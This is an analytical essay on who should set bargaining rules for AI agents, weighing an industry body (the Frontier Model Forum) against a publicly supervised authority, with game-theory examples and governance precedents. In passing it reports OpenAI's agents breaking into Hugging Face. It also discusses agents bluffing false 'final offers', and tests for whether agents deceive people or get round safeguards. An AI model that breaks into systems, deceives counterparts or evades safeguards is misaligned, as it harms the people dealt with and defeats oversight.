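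OpenEnv belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hundreds of members. So does the Agent2Agent message format, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced in August. Competitors are also working together on protocols that let agents talk to each other, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). If broader groups are doing the shared technical work, the strongest remaining reason for a developers-only body is that its members decide what to reward in training.

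Torges considers a more drastic option, in which developers build one joint system so that no separate systems need to bargain. He thinks this would be better for the world, especially in a close race, but expects developers to find compatible systems easier to arrange. To build a joint system, two companies would have to merge their teams or run a project together, whereas they could keep competing under a common rule.

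### Few parties, and a rule that enforces itself

Torges expects developers to find partners with little effort, because there are few of them and they know one another. The Forum has six members, so each could review a draft line by line.

Even a small group may disagree. Meta belongs to the Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reports. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. He was talking about safety rather than bargaining, but a company with that view is unlikely to welcome a common rule on how its agents divide a surplus.

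The argument also does not require a body that only developers can join. Torges suggests the Partnership on AI and two standards organisations, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as places where developers could negotiate. His reasoning explains why developers must take part, but not why they should decide alone.

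A common rule might also need little policing. In the concert game, if the seller's agent follows B and the buyer's agent switches to S, the buyer gets 0 instead of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains by defecting while the other cooperates, so an agreement to cooperate needs a way to detect and punish cheating. Torges concludes that an agreement on compatible features would largely enforce itself.

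This holds for a single deal, but developers release new versions of their agents and can change their demands. Under B, customers of the developer whose agents act for sellers only 20% of the time get 1.6 per deal on average. If its agents insist on S, those customers get nothing until the other developer gives way, and 2 per deal after that. They lose 1.6 on each failed deal and gain 0.4 on each later one, so holding out is worthwhile if the developer can expect more than four later deals for every one it loses. With agents making thousands of deals a day, a short standoff could easily be worth it. Torges acknowledges the incentive to hold out, and adds that a change of leadership could also undo an agreement.

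Some rules would not enforce themselves even in a single deal. If buyers' agents believe that a "final offer" is final, a seller's agent can get a higher price by bluffing. A ban on bluffing is therefore closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the concert game. So is a rule that the seller must hold the folding bike until Friday, because the seller gains by breaking it if someone offers more on Thursday. The claim that rules enforce themselves works best for rules about how to divide the gains, and only where both agents can see the payoffs.

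### How quickly the Forum has worked

A small group with technical expertise should be able to move quickly, but the Frontier Model Forum's record is mixed. It launched on 26 July 2023 with a mandate to set up ways of sharing safety information, and its members signed their information-sharing agreement 20 months later, on 28 March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers just to define what the agreement would cover.

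Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* describes how putting the agreement into practice took most of another year. By then, almost 31 months had passed since the Forum's launch. Formal standards bodies such as ISO also tend to take years, partly because national members comment and vote on successive drafts. The Forum took years even though it had only six members and they wanted to cooperate on the subject.

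The US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened its work on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The Forum answered the institute's request for advice on 9 March and published its brief on agent security 12 weeks later, on 3 June. February 2026 is a fairer starting point for judging the Forum's speed than its launch, 34 months before the brief, because agents were not an obvious priority in 2023.

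That is quick, but the Frontier Model Forum calls the brief a "preliminary overview", and it is not a rule. Two groups that are not bodies of frontier developers had also already published on the subject. The brief cites a list of risks for AI agents that OWASP, a software security organisation, published in December 2025, and guidance that the Cloud Security Alliance issued in February 2026.

Developers have agreed on general principles much faster. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten principles for responsible AI in December 2026, after about two months of negotiations. But a British nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the text after King Charles III brought the parties together, and it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. A promise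 to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" also does not specify whether an agent should choose B or S.

LaCasse also describes a US case with firmer dates. Developers made a set of safety commitments to the White House in September 2026, then agreed with its AI task force to carry out four of them by the end of December or January. The penalty for missing a deadline is unknown. Still, both this agreement and the British one progressed within months, after someone outside the industry convened the talks. They are better evidence that developers can act quickly when pushed than that an association of developers would act quickly on its own.

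### Agreeing before the market matures

One objection to Torges's argument is that, as agents make more deals, each developer will soon learn whether its customers are mostly buyers or sellers. Some can already guess. Amazon, a Forum member, has an enormous retail business, so it has more reason than most developers to expect its agents to act for sellers.

In the example, developers would still agree after learning a fair amount about which side their agents will mostly serve. Suppose a developer knows that its agents will act for sellers in either 80% or 20% of deals, and evidence is mounting for 20%. It would still choose B until it was about 78% sure of the 20% figure. Beyond that point, it would expect its agents to act for sellers in less than a third of deals, and it would prefer S.

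Developers who accept the objection have a reason to agree on rules early, while they are still uncertain who will gain from them. There still seems to be time. OpenAI wants its Dots personal assistants to be able to communicate with one another, but a member of its technical staff said on 1 December 2026 that the company was not actively working on this, as Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) reports. A developer that hasn't yet connected its own assistants to each other probably can't predict well who will gain when they deal with other developers' assistants.

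The Forum's record makes the timing tight, however. Its information-sharing agreement took roughly two years of active work to negotiate and implement. At that pace, a bargaining rule begun in early 2027 would reach agents around the start of 2029, when developers may know much more about which side of the bargaining their customers are on.

Early agreement is also risky, because developers who don't know who will benefit from a rule may not know how well it will work either. A formula that suits hotel bookings could work badly for electricity supplies and be hard to change later.

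Agreeing on part of the rule now is one way to reduce that risk. DiGiovanni suggests that agents might make partial commitments early and decide the rest after learning more. One example is to put a strong norm of impartiality in a model's written specification, where others could audit it. This norm would stop a developer from telling its agents to favour their own side simply because it is theirs.

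It would not decide between B and S, since an impartial agent could choose either. If developers postponed that choice, they would make it when they knew most about what they stood to lose. They could instead agree now on how to choose, for instance by committing to whichever rule turns out to give the highest average payoff across all their agents' deals. In the example that rule is B, and a developer that didn't yet know its share would accept B.

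## The case that a developers' association lacks the standing to set them

Torges's argument explains why developers might agree on a rule, but not why anyone else should accept it. A traveller whose agent follows rule B gets 1 while the hotel gets 4, whereas under rule S each would have got 2. The agent settled for 1 because six AI companies agreed on B, but their agreement doesn't justify that result to the traveller.

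People who raise this objection can grant that developers know more about agents than anyone else. That expertise may make developers' advice worth following, but it doesn't entitle them to choose how to divide gains among people they don't represent. A hotel would be sensible to follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice on prompt injection, as it would an electrician's advice on wiring, but nobody would let the electrician decide how the hotel and its guests should share the savings.

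### Where expertise runs out

Testing could settle part of the choice between B and S. Developers could measure how often agents reach a deal under each rule and how easily one side can cheat. If agents reached a deal 90% of the time under B, buyers would get 0.9 on average. Buyers would do worse under S only if it led to a deal less than 45% of the time. If tests showed that it did, even buyers would have a reason to want B, and nobody would need to argue about fairness.

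Suppose instead that both rules work equally well. B still creates a total of 5 and S only 4, while S still gives the worse-off side twice as much as B does. Whether the extra unit is worth halving the buyer's payoff is a judgement about fairness, and the developers' engineers have no more expertise in fairness than the hotel's guests do.

Some common rules don't raise this problem. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give the example of the rule of the road: everyone needs drivers to keep to the same side, but hardly anyone cares which, so no question of legitimacy arises. Message formats are similar. A handful of companies developed the USB connector in the 1990s, and few people felt they should have had a vote on its shape. A shared coin toss for the symmetrical concert game, with payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), would probably be as uncontroversial.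 But with B and S, everyone may want some rule and still disagree about which, and Buchanan and Keohane think this is when a body needs a right to choose.

### Buchanan and Keohane's test

Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. A body has it if it is justified in making rules and trying to get people to comply, and if those people have reasons to comply that don't depend on approving of each rule. They call these content-independent reasons. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule that seems pointless. A traveller who thinks B is unfair would also need a content-independent reason to comply.

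They deliberately set the standard lower than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and would rarely support the same institution if they supported only fully just ones. So to show that the Forum lacks the right to choose B, critics have to show that something is wrong with the Forum as the body that chooses, not merely that B is unfair.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose members are governments, so their standard doesn't exactly fit a trade association. But Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both a strong government and a real democratic public. Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, also notes that scholars have examined the legitimacy of private and mixed bodies. An association that wrote rules for a worldwide market would be close enough to these cases for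 the standard to be informative.

The test starts with a strong presumption that a global body needs the ongoing consent of democratic states. The Frontier Model Forum's description of its governance mentions no such consent. The Forum lists five formal comments to US government bodies and one appearance before Congress, which give officials some chance to question it but don't authorise it to make rules. It is unknown whether any government would authorise it. The Forum hasn't needed permission to publish advice, but under this test it would presumably need consent to set a rule on dividing gains.

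Buchanan and Keohane then ask whether a body avoids serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. Nothing in the Forum's documents suggests that it fails this test, and a rule on hotel prices is unlikely to change that. They also ask whether the body provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and whether a feasible alternative would provide significantly more. The Forum can cite its security guidance and research grants. It has no record on bargaining, so nobody knows whether it would do better there than the Agentic AI Foundation or a public standards body.

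Institutional integrity is harder to judge. A body fails this criterion if its conduct departs egregiously from its own procedures or goals. The Frontier Model Forum no longer mentions the advisory board it promised in 2023, and the charter promised in the same founding text doesn't appear in its list of publications. Its mandate was to set up information sharing among industry, civil society and government, but the 2025 agreement is between its member firms. The Forum says this is the position "at this stage", so the work may be unfinished.

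Buchanan and Keohane's example of failed integrity is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The Forum's lack of an advisory board is far less serious, but it would matter more if the Forum wrote bargaining rules, because the board was the only place in its governance that it had promised to academics and civil society.

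The Forum does worse on accountability. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability needs standards, information about whether a body meets them, and someone able to penalise it if it doesn't. They warn that a body can meet all three conditions and still answer to the wrong people, as the World Bank did when it was highly accountable to its largest donors. The Forum's board members all work for the companies that fund it. If the Forum chose a rule that hurt Amazon's sellers, Amazon could object at the next board meeting. A group of travellers hurt by the rule would have no similar way to object, unless the Forum has a complaints procedure it doesn't describe.

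Finally, outsiders must be able to learn how a body works, hear its reasons for controversial decisions, and challenge whom it answers to. The Forum publishes its board members' names and its total revenue, but its annual report doesn't include how the board votes or how much each company pays. It has consulted outsiders on technical work. The Forum says experts from inside and outside its member firms met every two months to discuss biological risks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum more recently published a draft system for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and invited comments until 21 December 2026.

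That consultation resembles the notice-and-comment procedure that Buchanan and Keohane recommend borrowing from administrative law. The Forum could use it for a bargaining rule too. But commenters could challenge only the draft rule and would still have no say in who makes the final choice.

Openness could also have a drawback. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by the political scientist David Stasavage suggesting that negotiators who bargain in public take more aggressive positions to impress their own side. A developer with many hotels among its customers might defend B more stubbornly if those hotels were watching. Buchanan and Keohane still favour a strong presumption of openness, because people can correct the problems it causes through further discussion but have no democratic way to correct decisions made in secret.

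They treat moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity as matters of degree, so a body's claim is stronger the better it does on each. By that standard, the Forum has a fair claim to offer guidance on security. Its claim to choose between B and S is weak, mainly because no government has authorised it to make that choice and the people who would be worse off can't hold it to account.

### The World Trade Organization's six principles

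In 2000, the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for developing international standards. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than 20 years. The principles matter because WTO members must use international standards as a basis for regulation. However, Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, stress that governments have some freedom over which standard they use and how.

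A private body isn't automatically ruled out. Weiss (2016) argues that, under the decision, the process for developing a standard is critical, not the name of the body behind it. His article appeared on the website of ASTM International, a private standards organisation that benefits from this reading, but the principles do mostly concern process. The table applies them to the Forum. Its transparency and openness requirements follow the English wording reproduced in *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求*, a page by the Chinese standards committee SAC/TC265.

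| Principle | Main requirement | What the Forum's documents show | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Interested parties in all WTO members can follow the work and have time to comment in writing | It publishes finished briefs and has invited comments on at least one draft | Whether it would publish a draft bargaining rule or answer comments on it |
| Openness | Relevant bodies from all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage | Only companies able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale can join | Whether outsiders could help draft a rule without joining |
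| Impartiality and consensus | The process favours no particular supplier or country and tries to reconcile opposing views | Representatives of six American companies make up the board | How the board votes and what it does with objections |
| Effectiveness and relevance | The standard meets real needs and doesn't distort competition | It has expertise in security but no published work on bargaining | Whether its rule would favour members' customers |
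| Coherence | The body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards | It promised at its launch to build on the work of groups such as the Partnership on AI | How it would divide the work with the Agentic AI Foundation or ISO |
| Development dimension | Developing countries can take part in practice | Its membership terms offer them no help to do so | Whether it would consult them on a rule |

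The Forum clearly fails on openness. It could publish drafts and explain its voting without changing what it is, but if it admitted hotel chains, consumer groups and national standards bodies as members, it would no longer be an association of frontier developers.

This failure means only that a Forum rule would probably not count as an international standard that governments have to consider. Companies could still use the rule, since plenty of industry groups write useful standards without meeting all six principles. The WTO agreement covers trade in goods, so it might not apply to a travel agent's software anyway. The principles are more useful here as a record of what governments expect from a body that writes rules for other people's markets, which includes letting those people take part.

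### Raz's defence of authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the usual way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they decide for themselves. This argument could justify the Forum's authority over travellers and hotels even if it didn't represent them, as long as it helped them do what they already had reason to do.

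Raz compared an authority to an arbitrator. Two people take a dispute to someone who weighs the reasons on both sides, and then they act on the decision without weighing those reasons again. If they reopened the question whenever they disliked the decision, they would lose the benefit of having an arbitrator. The arbitrator must also base the decision on the two people's reasons, not on self-interest.

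Raz's account works well for security. A small hotel wants to stop strangers from tricking its agent into revealing its minimum price, but it probably can't keep up with their methods. It will probably protect itself better by following the Forum's guidance than by relying on its own judgement. The Forum's authority would vary from one party to another. Raz's example was an expert pharmacologist, who may have no reason to defer to the government on the safety of drugs. A security company might likewise have no reason to defer to the Forum.

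His account also gives some support to the Forum setting rules that keep negotiations from breaking down. If agents would otherwise deadlock and leave both sides with nothing, the traveller and the hotel each do better under any rule that produces a deal. Raz thought that solving such problems could justify an authority, provided that enough people would follow it. Developers shape how their agents bargain, so they are better placed to get a rule followed than a body that can only make recommendations.

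But the same reasoning would also support a rival association that chose S. Both sides do better under either rule than in deadlock, so the argument shows that people have reason to follow whichever rule takes hold, but not who should choose it. It also doesn't apply to a traveller who could get a better deal at another hotel. That traveller would have no reason to accept the Forum's authority, even though the first hotel would.

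Raz's account can sometimes support a rule on dividing gains too. Like a developer serving both sides, someone who buys used bikes as often as they sell them does better overall under B, even though they lose out each time they buy. But most travellers never rent out hotel rooms and most shoppers never run shops, so the benefits of B in other people's deals give them no reason to accept it.

A defender of the Forum could reply that people have moral reasons as well as selfish ones, so if B really were the fairer rule, the traveller would have a reason to follow it despite getting less. But the traveller would then need grounds for believing that the Forum is good at identifying fair rules. Its members' technical skill isn't evidence of that, and they have customers and sales at stake, whereas an arbitrator shouldn't have a stake in the outcome.

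Philosophers disagree about whether meeting Raz's test gives anyone a right to rule. Stephen Darwall has argued that an expert does not gain standing to demand obedience just because someone would do better by following the expert's instructions. Buchanan and Keohane likewise think it makes sense to ask whether an institution is legitimate even when treating its rules as binding serves someone's interests better than judging each rule separately. The objection to the Forum therefore still holds against Raz's defence for rules that divide gains, but it loses much of its force for rules about security.

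### What critics of self-regulation have said

Public criticism of self-regulation grew in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and dozens of technology companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. The consumer group Public Citizen responded with *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, in which its AI policy director, J.B. Branch, wrote that the incident should "permanently put to rest the illusion" that voluntary industry initiatives can do the job of governing.

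The White House accord of September 2026, in which developers promised internal controls and outside audits, drew more criticism. Alaska Native News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" and Representative Yvette Clarke objecting to "another closed-door meeting". Michael Hiltzik's *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who summed up in three points what he thought the companies were really saying. One was "We agree not to give the public a voice."

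Hiltzik complains that industries ask to take part in rule-making so that they can steer and weaken the rules. He recalls that the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to regulate digital assets. Hiltzik thinks Bankman-Fried chose it because it was underfunded and overworked, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. Developers who set up their own body have even more control over how demanding it will be.

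These critics were discussing dangerous models, not how agents split a price, so only some of their criticism applies here. A company has an obvious reason to skip an expensive safety test, but less reason to break a rule that lets its agents close deals, at least while other companies follow it. Enforcement is therefore less of a concern for a rule like B. Marcus's point about the public's voice applies almost unchanged, because B and S affect members of the public differently and neither the accord nor the Forum gives them a say.

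Some supporters of industry standards accept part of this. The National reports that Hassabis, whose proposal led to the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, said in December 2026 that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone". He was praising principles that King Charles had presented, not discussing bargaining, but how to divide gains fairly seems to be a question of that sort. A Lawfare article that favours letting the industry write rules under federal supervision also notes that 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

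Others objected to the accord, but Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways, though he says it leaves other questions unanswered. Voluntary commitments avoid one problem of standing, since each company makes promises only about its own conduct.

### Rules that bind only members

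The Forum's defenders could say the same about a bargaining rule. Six companies would decide how to build their own products, and nobody else would have to do anything. Anthropic didn't need the public's permission to tell Claude not to lie in a negotiation, so it is hard to see why it should need permission to adopt the same rule as Google.

However, the members' agents act for people who never joined. The companies agree to B, but the traveller receives the payoff of 1. The rule would also affect outsiders on the other side of a deal. Suppose a shopper uses an agent from a developer outside the Forum, and every shop's agent comes from a member and insists on B. The shopper's agent can hold out for S, but it will get 0 if it does and 1 if it gives in. Giving in is therefore the shopper's best option, even though the rule doesn't bind the shopper. The rule may also affect people who aren't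 party to the deal, and developers who had no chance to join.

A user's acceptance of an agent's terms of service may not count for much as consent, for a reason suggested by Buchanan and Keohane's discussion of weak states. They doubt that such a state really consents to the WTO's rules when staying out would be so costly, because consent has to be substantially voluntary to confer legitimacy. If only one developer chose B, a traveller who disliked it could switch to a developer that chose S, although the two sides' agents might then deadlock. Once all the leading developers have adopted B, switching between them makes no difference.

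This is why a joint decision needs more justification than six separate ones. But travellers might not have much choice without an association either. If one developer's agents came to dominate hotel bookings, its rule could become the standard without anyone outside the company having a say. The objection is a reason not to let the Forum choose alone, but it doesn't show that leaving the choice to the market would be more legitimate.

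Members could try to meet it by making B a default that users can turn off. That would improve a rule on honesty or on when to ask for confirmation, but it would do less for a rule on dividing gains. If the traveller switches to S while the hotel's agent stays with B, there is no deal. Turning B off then only lets the traveller walk away, which helps if another hotel offers better terms but is of little use if every hotel's agent follows B.

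## The case for developers drafting under a public authority

Developers know how their agents bargain, but the travellers and hotels affected by the results have no say in the rules. One answer is for developers to write the technical content of a rule and for a body answerable to the public to approve, amend or enforce it.

For the hotel booking, developers might define a "final offer", work out how agents report payoffs on a common scale, and measure how often deals go through under B and under S. The authority would hear from hotels and travellers before choosing between B and S. It could also penalise a developer whose agents broke the rule.

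### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known plan of this kind addresses dangerous models rather than bargaining. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. It could be a federally overseen partnership between government and industry, or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

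The body would choose benchmarks and count any model that scored above its thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test what the models could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and check whether agents deceived people or tried to get round their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

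Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to build its own later and keep them secret from developers, who might otherwise train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

FINRA, his model, is a private non-profit that brokerage firms fund through membership fees. It writes and enforces rules for the industry, licenses securities professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join, so a firm can't escape a rule by resigning. To change a rule, FINRA generally has to file a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which invites public comment and can reject it.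 The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, which can then appeal to the SEC and, after that, to a federal court.

Hassabis is much vaguer about the public half of his plan. He asks for federal oversight but doesn't name the agency or say whether it could reject a standard. His board also has no seats for customers. Leaving them out may be reasonable for a body that tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but a choice between B and S affects customers directly.

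Within about a week, the idea had won support from other technology companies, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger role for government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.

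### Why the power to amend matters

Whoever writes the draft has an advantage, even if someone else must approve it. Suppose that without a common rule, half of all deals fail and the rest split evenly between B and S. Buyers then get an average of ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. An authority that cares most about the worse-off side would choose S, which gives buyers 2.

But suppose the developers submit B, and the authority can only accept or reject it. Rejecting B leaves buyers with 0.75 and accepting it gives them 1, so the authority accepts a rule it thinks is second best. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the advantage this gives the proposer in 1978, using the example of officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject.

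If the authority can amend the draft, it can replace B with S. Developers whose customers are mostly sellers would prefer B, but they would still have reason to accept S, because sellers get 2 under S and average ½ × 3 = 1.5 without a rule.

The authority also needs to know that S is an option. If the developers tested only B and reported that it works well, officials might not realise what they were giving up. Developers should therefore have to submit the alternatives they considered, with the test results for each and the payoffs to each side. This would add little work, since they would need most of that information to choose a rule themselves.

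### Why the companies went ahead without the government

The White House took an early interest in the idea. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the administration was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

By September the plan had stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. So the three companies decided to start the Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own, though some of their representatives still hoped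 to work with the government later. Both accounts rely on the same report in The Information, so they don't corroborate each other.

If the report is right, these companies didn't set out to avoid supervision. But a government that waits for consensus gives the most power to the companies that least want rules, because any large developer can prevent consensus by refusing to agree. Likewise, a developer that benefits when its agents bluff in bargaining could delay a ban on bluffing by objecting to it.

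The administration did obtain a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of controls. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

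| Layer | What each company promised in September | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from accessing technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
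| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. Doing without these could work for controls inside one company, but it would work badly for bargaining, because one auditor might pass an agent that insists on B and another an agent that insists on S, and the two agents would still deadlock.

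The accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Rules for how agents deal with one another can't be left to each company in this way. The companies' promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices is more relevant. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, so a public authority could come later.

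### Whether companies keep rules that nobody enforces

Developers would have a good case for doing without a public authority if industries usually kept their own rules. The best-known study of this looked at the chemical industry. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged public trust in chemical companies. A few years later the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that members had to adopt, but it had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

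King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked from 1987 to 1996 about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with higher emissions by this measure were more likely to take part in Responsible Care. While the programme was running, its members improved more slowly than non-members.

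Members and non-members differed in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the programme made anything worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for those differences using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. One possible reason is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it followed the codes. A developer whose agents bluff might likewise want to join an association that promises honest agents.

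Researchers could study Responsible Care only because a 1986 law made plants report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. There is no comparable public record of agents' negotiations. Even a government that left the rules entirely to developers could require them to report how often their agents fail to reach a deal, or how often the other side complains of a broken promise.

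The US nuclear industry has a better record. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its staff inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The grades can also affect what a company pays for insurance.

INPO had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and senior executives left. The private inspectors had much more influence once the regulator had closed the plant.

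INPO is only one case, and its members had an unusually strong reason to watch one another. A serious accident at any nuclear plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers have a weaker version of that reason. People cheated by one company's agent may become wary of agents in general, but a traveller losing $20 to a dishonest hotel agent would alarm the public far less than a nuclear accident.

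In July 2023 the Biden White House published voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, which 16 AI companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade each company on the eight commitments, based on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

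These scores may be too low, because a company can protect its weights without describing how. They may also overstate the commitments' effect, since companies had their own reasons to do some of what they had promised, as FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (November 2024) points out. After Trump won the election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

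A company can also change a promise openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe.

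That argument is reasonable, and a regulator might have accepted it. But Anthropic didn't need anyone's approval to make the change, whereas FINRA would have to persuade the SEC before dropping a rule that protects investors. Anthropic's reason also depended on what its competitors would do, and a rule binding all of them would have removed much of the problem.

### How much enforcement a rule for agents needs

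In these cases, companies gain by not complying, which isn't true of many rules for agents. A chemical company saves money by polluting, and a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. But neither side gains by breaking B in a single deal, so the failure of Responsible Care is little reason to expect developers to break it.

The chemical industry's record is a better reason to worry about a ban on bluffing. Suppose a false "final offer" earns the seller of a folding bike an extra $5, and auditors catch one bluff in 200. A penalty deters bluffing only if it costs the seller's side more than $5 × 200 = $1,000 per bluff caught. An association could write such a fine into its membership contract, but a developer that found it too expensive could leave. Compulsory membership, as in FINRA, prevents that.

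The rules that most need a public decision therefore often differ from those that most need policing. Almost everyone can accept that a final offer should be final, so an authority could approve that rule with little debate, but would then have to enforce it. The choice between B and S is much more controversial, but once the authority had made it, agents would usually have reason to comply.

| Rule | Is the choice controversial? | Does a side gain by breaking it in a single deal? | Main job for the authority |
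|---|---|---|---|
| Use a shared coin toss when payoffs are (3,2) and (2,3) | Hardly | No, if both agents can see the coin | Little or none |
| Choose B when payoffs are (4,1) and (2,2) | Yes | No, if the other agent sticks to B | Approve or amend the rule |
| Don't call an offer final unless it is | Hardly | Often | Detect and penalise breaches |
| Hold the bike until Friday after promising to | Hardly | Yes, if someone offers more on Thursday | Make sure the buyer gets compensation |

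B would still need some protection from developers that insist on S when they release new versions of their agents. An authority could require them to apply before making a change, and to keep following B while it considered the application.

### Whether the authority could check the drafters

The authority might not know enough to judge what developers give it. Industry insiders say that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the technical expertise and funding to examine frontier models properly, ETV Bharat reports. Some of the companies planning the Standards Authority want it to do more of the testing, so they have an interest in this criticism. Even so, a public body would probably struggle to match the salaries and computing budgets of the companies it checks.

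Checking how agents bargain should be easier than checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Acting as mystery shoppers, officials could give a seller's agent a minimum price of $50, have a buyer's agent haggle with it, and see whether it called $65 its final offer and then accepted less. If an agent bluffed in 1% of such deals, officials would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bluff in 300 independent trials (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The tests would work only if the agent behaved the same way in them as in real deals. They also wouldn't show whether B is fair, but officials wouldn't need machine-learning expertise to decide that.

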